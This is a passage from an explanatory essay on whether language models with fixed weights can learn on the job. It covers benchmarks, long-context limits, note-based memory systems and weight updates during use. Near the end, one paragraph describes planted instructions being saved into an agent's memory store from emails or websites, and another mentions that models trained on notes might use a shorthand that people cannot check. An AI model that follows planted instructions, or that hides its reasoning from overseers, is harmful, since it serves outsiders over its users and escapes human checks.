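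To check that the models could not answer from memory, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, the best model in their study, 1,000 of the tasks without the documents. It solved 0.9% of them. This shows that the documents are necessary, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts in them are new. Most people would also fail a question about a firm's expense policy if they couldn't see the policy, even though the concepts in it are ordinary.

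With the documents, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%. They did worst on tasks that required them to infer a rule from data. These results seem to support Byrnes, but the grading is strict. Tasks have about 17 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only about 24% of the tasks (0.92¹⁷). Real errors tend to occur together, so the true proportion of requirements met may be quite different. Still, a model could understand most of each document and score low because it often overlooked a detail.

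The follow-up study makes this reading somewhat more plausible. It traced requirements of this kind back to the task and the document. About 72% of them appeared outright in the text, and another 21% followed from the checks it described. Only 0.4% were impossible to derive, so the models had nearly all the information they needed. The study also tried twelve existing methods for helping models learn from a context, but they gained little over putting the whole document in the prompt, so arranging the text better was apparently not enough.

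GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, when no model could play ARC-AGI-3 at all, so its score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The test also lacks the feature that matters most to Byrnes, because a specialist could read each document in an hour. A new branch of mathematics takes years to read, and its later chapters are meaningless to someone who has looked at the earlier ones without learning them.

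### Could a model learn chess in one session?

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI, thinks that learning in context can teach a model only the rules of a game and could not take it to the level of the best human players. In chess, for example, a child can learn how the pieces move in an afternoon and then improve for twenty years.

His reason is that models acquire the ability to learn in context mainly by predicting ordinary text, where using earlier passages helps to predict later ones. Nesov grants that a model needs far fewer examples in context than in training. But he thinks it grasps new concepts less well in context than through training, and that the skills it gains in context are much weaker than those from reinforcement learning.

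He thinks more memory alone would not solve this. He calculates that current chips could give each user 85 gigabytes of temporary numbers that change as the model reads, at an extra cost of about $10 per million tokens. That is enough for almost any skill, but like Byrnes on recurrent networks, he thinks the obstacle is training, because developers have no method that would fill that memory well enough.

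Another commentator objected that chess takes a lot of computation to learn, especially without the self-play and search that AlphaZero used. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. If a written game takes about 300 tokens, those games would fill 13 billion tokens, while a context of a million tokens holds about 3,300 games, with no room for thoughts about them. A more efficient learner might not need 44 million games, since people become grandmasters with far fewer. But people also think about their games, and a language model's thoughts would take up context too.

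Ordinary chess is a poor test of the claim, because the training data contain enormous numbers of games and books about strategy. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues got around this by telling GPT-4 that the knights and bishops had swapped starting places, then asking whether short sequences of opening moves were legal. GPT-4 was much less accurate than with the normal arrangement, which suggests that it relied on familiar openings. However, GPT-4 was an early model, and the test was about legal moves rather than good ones.

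A direct test would have a model play an invented game as deep as chess a few thousand times in one session, then compare it with people who had practised for as long. Results on ARC-AGI-3 make it quite likely that a leading model would soon play competently. Nesov and his critics disagree about whether it would keep improving after the hundredth game or stay at the level of a thoughtful beginner, and scores on eight-minute puzzles can't show which would happen.

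### New results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics can also test for learning beyond the training data, because nobody has published the answer and a model that solves one has to produce something new during the session. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had discussed since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if no single line in a network of points and lines is the only link between two parts, one can choose a collection of closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. In a pyramid with a triangular base, for example, the outlines of the four faces form such a collection, because every edge borders two faces.

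A proof of this kind is strong evidence that a model can reach a conclusion no human had reached. In a long proof, the model also has to establish intermediate results and build on them, which is one way of retaining what it has learned. How much it had to learn along the way is harder to determine. A proof may combine known methods in a new order, in which case Byrnes would say that every concept in it was already in the weights. A proof that introduced a family of new concepts and used them with ease would be evidence against his view.

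Another weakness of company announcements is that readers seldom learn how many other problems the model failed to solve. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős trial uses a fixed list of 68 open problems, so failures are counted too, and a fixed budget for each problem, so a success can't be the result of unlimited attempts. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, ranging from some that turned out to be easy once somebody looked at them properly to some that have resisted experts for decades.

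A failure in such a trial is hard to interpret, although a solution is informative. Mathematicians, whose brains change as they learn, had not solved these problems either, so a model's failure may have nothing to do with its fixed weights. In Byrnes's sealed country, the discoveries of one decade also supply the concepts for the next. The trial uses unrelated problems and treats each one separately, so it can't show whether a model's tenth result benefits from the previous nine.

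### What happens as the context fills

Learning over a longer period would require a longer context, and models use long contexts less well than short ones. In early tests, the model had to find a sentence hidden in a long text. This soon became easy because the question and the sentence usually shared words. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a test without such overlap. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short texts, although their makers advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

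One possible explanation is that the shares of attention in a standard attention layer must add up to one, however many tokens there are. Suppose the important token matches well enough to get 150 times the weight of each irrelevant one. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, its share is 150/1,150, or 13%. Among 100,000, it is about 0.15%. A trained model can counteract this by making its matches sharper, and its many attention mechanisms can specialise, but each additional token still competes for a share.

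Dilution can't be the whole explanation. In another 2025 experiment, Yufeng Du and colleagues padded mathematics, coding and reading tasks with irrelevant text, and checked that models could still recite the relevant parts perfectly. The models' answers still got worse as the text grew, by between 14% and 85%. This happened even when the padding was blank space and when the researchers blocked the models from attending to it, so the length itself did harm. This result is more troubling for an argument about learning than a failure to find a sentence would be, because a model may be able to repeat a lesson from its context and still reason less well with it.

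Newer models are better at recalling text from long conversations. One common test includes several nearly identical requests in a long conversation, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in February 2026, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months earlier. Opus 4.6 still did better on conversations a quarter as long, scoring above 90%. But the same model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 a month later, so better recall of text does not by itself make a model good at learning from what it does.

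OpenAI still tries to avoid a full context. Bigio and Sanders write that a fuller window can slightly impair performance, and give this as one reason for summarising old moves even though GPT-5.6 Sol could still have read many of them. In practice, a session without summaries is therefore shorter than the advertised window allows.

People often get better over the course of a long project. The writer Gwern Branwen points out that a person who fails at some step early in a project will often repeat it until she almost always succeeds, and that she still benefits months later, after the equivalent of millions of tokens of other experience. He doubts that attention over a context window could explain this. One of his readers replied that the difference between people and models has less to do with continuing to learn than with learning better from few examples. Results on ARC-AGI-3 have since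 shown that models can also learn very well from few examples, at least over periods of eight minutes.

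## Can notes, tools and stored memories replace weight updates?

An employee who learns something in March can still use it in November, and no session lasts that long. But before a session ends, a model could write down what it has learned and read it in later sessions. If such notes are good enough, premise 3 is false in practice, and fixed weights don't prevent a system from learning a job.

### The case for long contexts and good notes

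Dario Amodei defended a view of this kind in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He said that learning on the job might turn out not to be a barrier, because models already have broad knowledge and skills from training, and a context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He regards still longer contexts as an engineering problem. Developers would have to train models on longer inputs and find enough computer memory to serve them.

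Epoch AI makes a similar case by estimating how much context a job would need. If an office worker reads 30,000 tokens of text a day and thinks the equivalent of another 60,000, that rounds up to 100,000 a day, or about 35 million a year. Ten billion tokens would hold about eight months of continuous recording of the worker's screen. Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing thirtyfold each year, which would take them from a million tokens to ten billion in less than three years. Advertised sizes have not kept up that pace. Gemini 3's window is no larger than its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take ten million tokens, but decided not to release it because it cost too much to run.

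Notes reduce the need for long context windows. When a model finishes a task, it can write a few short reminders that every later session will see, such as "this company wants its reports in German", and a much longer account of the work that later sessions can open if they need it. Unlike the reminders, the long account takes up space in the context only when the model reads it.

Defenders of relying on notes argue that most of what a model has to learn in a particular job is information about that firm, its customers and its software, which notes can hold. Greater intelligence can come from the next model, which the developer trains anyway. People also keep gaining knowledge during their careers, even though their abstract reasoning declines after early adulthood.

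Notes also have practical advantages. They are available as soon as the model has written them, and a person can read, correct or delete them. A new model can use its predecessor's notes as soon as it is released, whereas a firm that had trained its own copy of the old model would have to repeat that training on the new one.

### From an action to a note and back

Suppose a model checks invoices for an accounting firm. It adds up an order from a supplier and gets 1,000 euros, but the invoice is for 1,200. The model reports an error, and an accountant replies that this supplier's prices already include 20% tax. A memory system has to use this exchange to improve the model's work next month.

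The model uses the reply to judge the result of its action, then writes a note that invoices from this supplier include tax, so it should divide the total by 1.2 before comparing it with the order. It could also write a short program that makes the correction automatically. The harness stores the note or program with a description that a later search is likely to match, such as "invoice total higher than order". Next month the model meets another mismatch, searches the store, reads the note and approves the invoice. If the tax rate later changes to 21%, the model has to revise the note, or it will confidently calculate the wrong pre-tax total.

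Each step can go wrong. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether a memory is still in the store, whether the system finds it, whether the model uses it and whether using it improves the result. Asking the model to repeat the tax rule tests only the first two, so the model could repeat it correctly and still reject the invoice.

Outside the laboratory, judging the result is often the hardest step. The accountant corrected the model at once, but many mistakes are discovered months later or never. If a model writes a note without detecting its mistake, it will record the mistake as the right approach.

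### Training a model to take notes

To write a useful note, a model has to identify what it learned in the current session, since a fresh copy will lack only that. It also has to guess how the copy will interpret the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many trivial facts, and models have tended to mention remembered details when they were irrelevant.

Developers could use reinforcement learning to improve how models write and use notes. After a model finishes a training task, it writes notes, and a fresh copy receives them along with a new task. The software scores the notes by how well the copy does, minus a small penalty for length. Most of the new tasks should resemble the old one, so that useful notes earn a reward. Some should be unrelated, so that the copy also learns when to ignore the notes.

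For example, the copy might get ten similar tasks and ten unrelated ones, with a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens of notes. With a 40-token note about tax, it solves eight of the similar tasks and nine of the unrelated ones. The score is 17/20, or 0.85, and the penalty is negligible. With a full log of 4,000 tokens, it also solves eight of the similar tasks, but the log distracts it and it solves only seven of the others. The score is 15/20 − 0.04 = 0.71. The software would adjust the weights to make notes like the short one more likely. To teach the model to revise notes, the developer could run a longer chain of copies, each of which can edit the notes before passing them on.

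Training a model to manage its own notes is a form of meta-learning. The weights change only before release, and the model writes later lessons to a file. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists several research systems that use feedback to learn rules for managing memory, including Memory-R1 and MemRL. The approach has two likely weaknesses. A model trained only to write useful notes may develop a shorthand that people can't check. And if a note becomes useful only after six months, the reward for writing it won't arrive until then, so developers would have to train mainly on notes that help sooner.

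### How much fits into the notes

The reminders that every session sees compete for space with the work. Suppose a model has a window of 1,000,000 tokens and reserves 500,000 for the task at hand, which leaves 500,000 for reminders. If it completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of reminders about each, it adds 10,000 tokens a day:

500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days

At 10,000 tokens a day, the space is full after 50 days. This estimate is pessimistic, because most people memorise far less than that in a working day, and many reminders could give only the location of the details. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

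The plan is for a new model to arrive before the space runs out and compress the reminders it inherits. How long the freed space lasts depends mostly on the size of the new model's window. If the new model cuts 500,000 tokens of reminders to 250,000 and has the same window, it can add another 250,000, which takes 25 days. If its window is twice as large and the task still needs 500,000 tokens, the space for reminders grows to 1,500,000 tokens, which leaves room for 125 days of additions after the same compression. Repeated compression also discards details, some of which may matter. Patel made this complaint about Claude Code's summaries.

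Moving details to files outside the window makes the store as large as the firm likes, but doesn't change how much can reach the model at once. At the 17 bits or so that a written token can hold, a full window of a million tokens carries

1,000,000 × 17 bits = 17,000,000 bits, or roughly 2 megabytes

A memory bank might store a thousand terabytes of records, but no more than 2 megabytes of text, about the size of one phone photo, can directly affect any one decision by the model. By comparison, a network with 100 billion weights of one byte each holds 100 gigabytes, although it may use only some of those weights for a given token.

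For most decisions, 2 megabytes is plenty. The tax rule, for example, takes up one line. A model can also run a program over the whole store, for instance to calculate how late each of 50,000 customers usually pays, and read only the result. The limit matters more when a good judgement depends a little on each of a great many past cases and nobody can say in advance what to calculate from them. A radiologist may have seen 100,000 scans, which would take up 25 million tokens even at 250 tokens per scan, Epoch AI's estimate for a screenshot.

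### Repeating what worked

Notes can help a model recall a fact, repeat a procedure or do better at a new task. The large assistants already recall facts from earlier chats, with the lapses described above. Experiments from 2026 better show how well notes work for procedures and new tasks.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested an agent on 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank. In each task, another language model plays a customer, and the agent must find the relevant rules in about 700 documents and make the right changes to a database. A program then checks the database. The agent attempted all 97 tasks, then repeated the whole set three times with new conversations.

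One version of the agent kept no notes. A second learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and wrote one rule about when to do what. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after every failure. With the open-weights model Mistral Large, the first version succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts, the second in 10.3% and the third in 17.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% without notes to 39.7% with corrections, and by its fourth attempt it was solving 48 of the 97 tasks.

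The weights stayed the same, so the notes must have produced the improvement. However, each correction contains the solution and the agent then gets the same task again, so the notes might merely store answers. Tablan and colleagues deny this, arguing that the agent has to recognise from a new conversation which rule applies. They also had Mistral Large and Claude read each other's notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with notes from Claude, the stronger model, well above what it had achieved with its own. Claude gained a little from Mistral's notes. This supports the claim that notes can remain useful after the model that wrote them is replaced.

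The first-round results suggest that lessons about one task helped little with others. By the last tasks of that round, the agent's store already held lessons from most of the rest. Yet with corrections, Mistral Large solved only nine tasks, compared with six without notes, and Claude solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it means that the experiment mainly concerns repeated procedures, though much office work consists of these.

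The agent also learned far less from its own attempts than from being told the answer. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without notes, it solved five after learning from verdicts and 22 after corrections. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. The verdicts and corrections were always right, unlike real customers' complaints.

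### New tasks of a familiar kind

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, had each agent work through several blocks of 50 tasks, such as database questions, requests that needed software tools, or simulated science experiments. The only feedback was whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers then tested it on new tasks from every block, including blocks it had finished long before.

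All the agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights and differed in how they stored their lessons. ReasoningBank writes a lesson after each task and later retrieves the one from the task whose request was most similar to the new one. GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions that the model sees in every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the notes and the harness's code. Before learning, the agents succeeded in about 62% of the test tasks. By the end, GEPA had raised the success rate by an average of 3.7 percentage points, ReasoningBank by 2.5 and Meta-Harness by 1.4.

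These gains are small partly because the agents lost some of what they had learned. Just after practising each kind of task, GEPA scored on average 6.2 points above its starting level on it, the largest gain of the three, but it also harmed performance on the other kinds the most. In one sequence, requests in the first block left out a necessary detail, so the agent had to ask for it. Every request in the next block was complete, and asking unnecessary questions lowered the score. GEPA's agent rarely asked at first, then asked in 29.8% of the incomplete requests after the first block, but in only 11.2% after the second. Its gain on incomplete requests shrank from 15.5 points to 2.5.

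This looks like catastrophic forgetting, but it happened in a text that anyone could read. The system replaced one rule with its opposite. An instruction to ask only when a necessary detail is missing would have suited both blocks, just as weights of 4 and 1 fitted both café bills. Mixing the tasks helps when a developer trains a network, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem here. In a longer sequence with four kinds of task, GEPA gained 5.8 points when the tasks came in blocks and only 0.9 when they came in mixed order, because the lessons competed for space in the same instructions.

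Chen and colleagues tested methods with a fairly simple routine for writing and finding notes, and did not warn the agents that the tasks would change. A more capable model that managed its own notes might have written the better rule. Still, the experiment shows that keeping lessons in text doesn't automatically protect old ones.

One remedy would be to reject any change that breaks something the agent could already do. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared one such method, RELAI-VCL, with GEPA and Meta-Harness on difficult computing tasks, using GPT-5.5. Each method first improved the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added ten new tasks, tested the agent on all 22, and let each method work on the full set. The agent attempted each task twice in every test.

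| Method | 12 tasks, after one round | 22 tasks, before the second round | 22 tasks, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 15 of 24 attempts | 25 of 44 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 | 34 of 44 |

After the first round, GEPA's instructions had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included details of particular tasks. They helped on the tasks it had practised but made no real difference on the larger set. RELAI-VCL did best at every stage. Wang and colleagues conclude that improvements add up only if the method checks for damage while it searches, but the numbers are too small to establish this, since RELAI-VCL's gain in the second round was two attempts out of 44. The researchers also work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. In a real job, the check would often be impossible,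 because nobody can repeat last month's conversation with a customer to see whether the new notes would have made it go worse.

### An agent that chooses its own experiments

In all these experiments, someone gave the agent tasks and told it how well it had done, whereas premise 2 is about a learner who finds things out for herself. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) came closer to this with Eko, a coding assistant that controls a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads text descriptions of its surroundings and types commands to walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The researchers told Eko to be curious but gave it no goal.

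Thirteen copies of Eko, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours on separate islands. Every hour, the software cleared the context and reset the island, so each copy kept only its files. The agents built towers, invented a form of bowling and drew pictures with the cubes. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a cube thrown during a jump went unusually high, and suspected that the cube kept the speed of the jump. It therefore predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, and confirmed this with a test.

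Afterwards, each agent got one hour for each of four goals it had not been told about before, as did 13 copies with no experience. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the highest peak, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, compared with only two of the newcomers. Both groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

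To find out whether the notes caused the difference, Cloos and colleagues deleted specific pieces of knowledge from them. Throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, which an agent needs to build more than two such towers. When the researchers removed every mention of this from one agent's files, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, but did as well as before on the other goals. Another agent took a minute to throw a cube onto the peak when it had its notes on jumping, and 19 minutes when it didn't. The island's designers hadn't known this throw was possible.

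So a fixed-weight system can discover something by its own experiments, keep it in a file and use it days later for a purpose it didn't have at the time. This is good evidence against the strict form of premise 3. But the discoveries were simple enough to state in a sentence each. The agents act by typing commands, so they never needed the kind of bodily control that Patel's saxophone student has to acquire. They also didn't build up a long series of ideas in which understanding the later ones required mastering the earlier ones.

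The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. This was false, and its towers improved when the researchers deleted the note. A wrong note can persist because an agent that believes it may never try the thing that would disprove it. Sometimes an agent does try again. One had recorded that nobody could place the rock, but later tried from higher up and succeeded. But the agents rarely deleted anything, and their files kept growing.

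### Finding the right note in a growing store

As a store of notes grows, searches tend to return the wrong note more often. Suppose only one note is relevant to a request, but one in every hundred looks relevant. A search of 100 notes finds just the right one, while a search of 10,000 finds a hundred candidates and has to rank the right one near the top. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where an old note is still on the disk but ranks too low for the model to see it.

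Chen and colleagues observed a related problem in stores holding lessons from at most 200 tasks. Requests with a missing detail and complete requests used nearly the same words. After both blocks, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the wrong block for 52% of the incomplete requests, and its gain on them fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. Requiring closer matches would not have helped, because requests of different kinds were as similar to each other as requests of the same kind.

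Saved notes can help an agent more if it uses them only for the kind of task they came from. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair nine kinds of faulty programs and save short lessons as they went. An agent that applied its latest lesson to every kind of program averaged 0.713 over the whole sequence. An agent that learned nothing scored 0.775, so the lessons did more harm than good. When the researchers used the same lessons only for the kind of program they came from, the score rose to 0.816.

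But Cheng and colleagues labelled the programs by kind, and a real invoice doesn't come labelled with the old lesson it resembles. Deciding that two problems are alike despite different wording, or different despite the same wording, takes judgement. A language model is much better at this than a program that compares words, so one answer is to let the model search for itself, read several possible matches and discard the unsuitable ones. That takes time and tokens, and the model first has to realise that it should search.

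An agent that reads emails and websites and saves what seems useful can also save an instruction that somebody planted, and then follow it in later sessions. Suppose one outside document in 10,000 puts a harmful note into the store and nobody ever finds or deletes such notes. After 10,000 documents, the chance that the store holds at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, people can inspect and clean the store, which is much harder to do with weights.

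### Is a note a memory or only a memo?

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) object that a model with a growing memory store is like a novice with a growing library. In a 1981 study they cite, physics beginners sorted problems by appearance, grouping those with a slope together, while experts sorted them by the principle needed to solve them. The experts had organised their knowledge differently, and a larger collection of solved problems would not have reorganised the beginners' knowledge in the same way.

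The researchers support this with a theorem about combining things. Suppose a paint company has 100 paints and wants to predict how long any mixture of two will take to dry. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible mixtures. The model's notes record the results for the mixtures the company has tested, and the model is always right about those. For untested mixtures it studies similar cases in its notes and is right 60% of the time. If the notes cover a share x of all mixtures, its overall accuracy is

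x + (1 − x) × 0.6

To reach 90%, x has to be at least 0.75, so the company must test about 3,700 mixtures. A learner that finds the rule may need far fewer. If a mixture's drying time is the average of its two paints' drying times, the learner has to discover only 100 numbers, and a few hundred tests could be enough. The advantage of finding the rule increases with the number of paints, because the number of possible mixtures grows with the square of that number, while the number of individual drying times grows only in proportion to it.

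The calculation is correct, but the 60% is an assumption, and most of the dispute is about that figure. A fixed-weight model could write a program that works out the 100 drying times from a few hundred tests, save it and run it for every new mixture. The model would then be close to 100% accurate on untested mixtures and would not need to test them. Xu and colleagues accept that rules and programs in a model's context can work on new cases, and that their theorem does not apply when the model already reaches the target with the help of its notes. They have not compared a leading model that keeps notes with one that updates its weights, at equal cost. They say their view about performance would be wrong in any field where notes did as well as weight updates.

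The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing that we should measure how well a model handles cases its notes don't cover. In the bank experiment, lessons about one task hardly helped with the others, but Eko's notes did help with new goals on the same island. Whether notes help with new cases seems to depend on whether the model can find a rule it can state. Byrnes would add that the model must be able to understand the rule using concepts it already has.

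Xu and colleagues also argue, independently of the 60% figure, that however well a model does with its notes, it loses the ability when they are taken away, whereas a person who has absorbed a lesson has it everywhere. Defenders of notes can reply that a firm has no reason to take them away. The objection is stronger when the notes are available but the model fails to consult them. An experienced auditor may feel that something is wrong with an ordinary-looking invoice before she can say what. If a model detects nothing odd about the invoice, nothing prompts it to search its notes. Reminders that are always in the context partly solve this, so the 500,000 tokens reserved for them matter more than the unlimited disk space.

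### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The auditor's feeling is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but can't fully put into words. Patel's saxophone student and the technician who recognises macrophages need it too. If much of what people learn at work is tacit, even a model's most careful notes will leave it out.

Epoch AI accepts that a summary in words loses a great deal, but doesn't think this settles the question. A model with a large enough context window could keep the experience itself instead of summarising it. When idle, it could review recent work and connect it with what it already knew, a technique called sleep-time compute. The developer could also store experience as cached keys and values and optimise them for later use. Each token's keys and values can hold far more than 17 bits, so the 2-megabyte limit wouldn't apply, but people couldn't read the store and it would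 work only with the model that produced it.

Examples often convey what a description can't. One rewritten paragraph was enough to show a model Patel's style. A harness could save twenty such paragraphs, perhaps 4,000 tokens in total, and add them to every later session, so nobody would have to define his style. This has a good chance of working for tasks that a model can learn from a few examples.

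Recognising macrophages is harder, since the technician may have learned from thousands of slides. A model could save the slides with her colleague's answers, write a program that trains a small image-recognition network on them, and then use that network as a tool, like a calculator. The language model's own weights would stay fixed, and the tacit knowledge would be in a file. Somebody who believes premise 3 could fairly object that the learning still happened through weight updates, only in another network. But according to the argument, a system with fixed weights can't acquire the skill, and this system would have acquired it. The approach is limited to skills that can be separated from everything else the model does, so it suits recognising a cell under a microscope much better than knowing which of ten research projects is worth two years of work.

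A model won't necessarily use a long record well, either. Epoch AI mentions Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model manages a vending machine over a long period. Some models went off course and lost large sums long before they had filled their context windows. Users have noticed a similar problem in long conversations, where a model can keep repeating an old mistake until they give up and start again. These observations date from 2025, and newer models are better, but a year's record of someone's work would contain many old mistakes, which the model would have to learn from without imitating.

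## What happens when weights are updated during use?

A developer could train a model on a year of its work, so that the lessons end up in its weights, instead of having it reread that year's mistakes. Premise 4 would then be false, and if premise 3 is right, the model should gain the kinds of skill that notes can't hold. *Perspectives on continual learning*, which reports a survey on the subject, gives three useful conditions for judging such attempts. An effective continual learner makes lasting updates while in use, learns new abilities efficiently from them, and doesn't catastrophically forget old ones. It is easy to satisfy one condition at the expense of another. For example, a model that never changes avoids forgetting but makes no lasting updates.

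### Why training every night goes wrong

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the accountant's assistant each night on that day's transcripts. Much of a transcript is wrong turns and text the model wrote itself, and ordinary fine-tuning makes the model more likely to repeat all of it. The developer therefore needs a way to pick out the lesson before training. Even then, "our financial year begins in April" is a single example. After training on it many times, the model may recite the sentence perfectly and still put June in the second quarter, although at this firm June is in the first.

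The training also damages other abilities. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems substantially lowered its scores on trivia, everyday physics and sentence completion. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old training material with the new. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned six tasks in a row. Without replay, it ended with 19.3% of its original recall of the first task. When half of the training material for each task came from earlier tasks, it retained 84.8%.

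Replay takes time away from new material. The model learned 38.1% of the second task with replay, compared with 45.8% without it. Each old lesson also gets less practice as lessons accumulate. Each earlier sentence came up about twelve times during the second task but about twice during the sixth, because the same amount of practice had to cover five times as many sentences. An assistant with years of experience would have far more to review.

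With or without replay, the model learned less of each new task, from 54.8% of the first to about 18% of the sixth. This method confines each weight to a fixed range, which may explain some of the decline. But ordinary networks can also become worse at learning during long training, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common kind of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Suppose the unit adds a constant to its input, the inputs lie between 0 and 5, and earlier training has pushed the constant down to −10. The total is now always negative, so the output is always zero. A small change to the constant does not affect the output, so gradient descent does not change it, and the unit keeps outputting zero.

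In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. With standard training, its accuracy on a new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler model. The network kept learning when they used continual backpropagation, which tracks how much each unit contributes and occasionally replaces one of the least useful with a new one. The new unit's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes the outgoing weights.

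Sutton and Javed claim in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the same ideas make forgetting curable, but that goes well beyond this experiment. Dohare and his colleagues measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much it remembered of the old ones. A unit that contributes nothing to the current task may still be needed for an earlier one.

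### The cost of a model for each user

If an assistant learns from each user by updating its weights, it needs a separate copy of the weights for each user, which makes it much more expensive to run. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the hardware reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, one reading takes 25 milliseconds. With shared weights, the server can use that reading to produce a token for each of 100 users. With 100 separate copies, it would need 100 readings, or 2.5 seconds, and 10,000 gigabytes of memory.

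Low-rank adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier, avoid most of this cost. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million weights. An adapter can represent a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, one with 8 columns and the other with 8 rows:

10,000 × 8 + 8 × 10,000 = 160,000 numbers

Each user's correction, called an adapter, has 0.16% as many parameters as the large matrix. All users share that matrix, and the server adds each user's correction to it. According to Transformer, an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, but the method suits small changes better than large new skills.

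Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, and *ReasonCACHE* counts this as protection against forgetting. But the model then loses the new skill, and the adapter may still interfere with older abilities while it is attached.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training avoids the shortage of examples by training the model on the text it is reading. The model predicts each next token, sees the actual token and adjusts some of its weights to reduce the error. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published a version with 3 billion weights. Its attention covered only a limited stretch of recent text, so it could retain older information only in the changing weights. Before release, an outer process trained the starting weights so that these updates would be useful. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted about as well as one with full attention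 and ran 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at retrieving a single hidden detail.

The small memory module in Google's Titans design updates itself on surprising input and lets old contents decay. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the outer training process teaches the module what to store and what to discard. After fine-tuning, Titans, whose largest version had 760 million weights, scored above 90% on a test that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens. Dorovatas and colleagues object that such a module moves catastrophic forgetting to another part of the system, since the module can overwrite its own contents.

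Models that update their weights during use make premise 4 literally false, but the changes normally last only as long as the text. Updating weights this way uses less compute than a long context window and can serve as an alternative to one.

Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, tries to connect quick changes with lasting ones. Its model, Hope, chains together blocks that update at different rates. To see why this could help, suppose a bakery normally sells 100 loaves a day but sells 200 a day during a week-long festival. Each evening, a fast estimate moves halfway towards that day's sales, and a slow one moves 1% of the way. By the end of the week, the fast estimate is about 199 and the slow one about 107. The fast estimate was useful during the festival, and the slow one is still close to normal sales.

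In the most relevant experiment, researchers replaced blocks of an existing 8-billion-weight Llama model and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, studying the second language removed most of the benefit of studying the first. Each added level of memory restored some of that benefit, and with three levels the model did nearly as well as if it had studied only one language. So later material can interfere with what a model learned from earlier text, even when all of that text is still in the context.

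Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Hope probably just forgets a little less. People still supplied the model with neatly packaged data, and the tests did not check whether it could gain new skills in realistic settings. The versions of Hope trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion weights. Nearly all of those weights can change during a session, so serving each user a separate version would be even harder than with Titans.

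### Using the context to teach the weights

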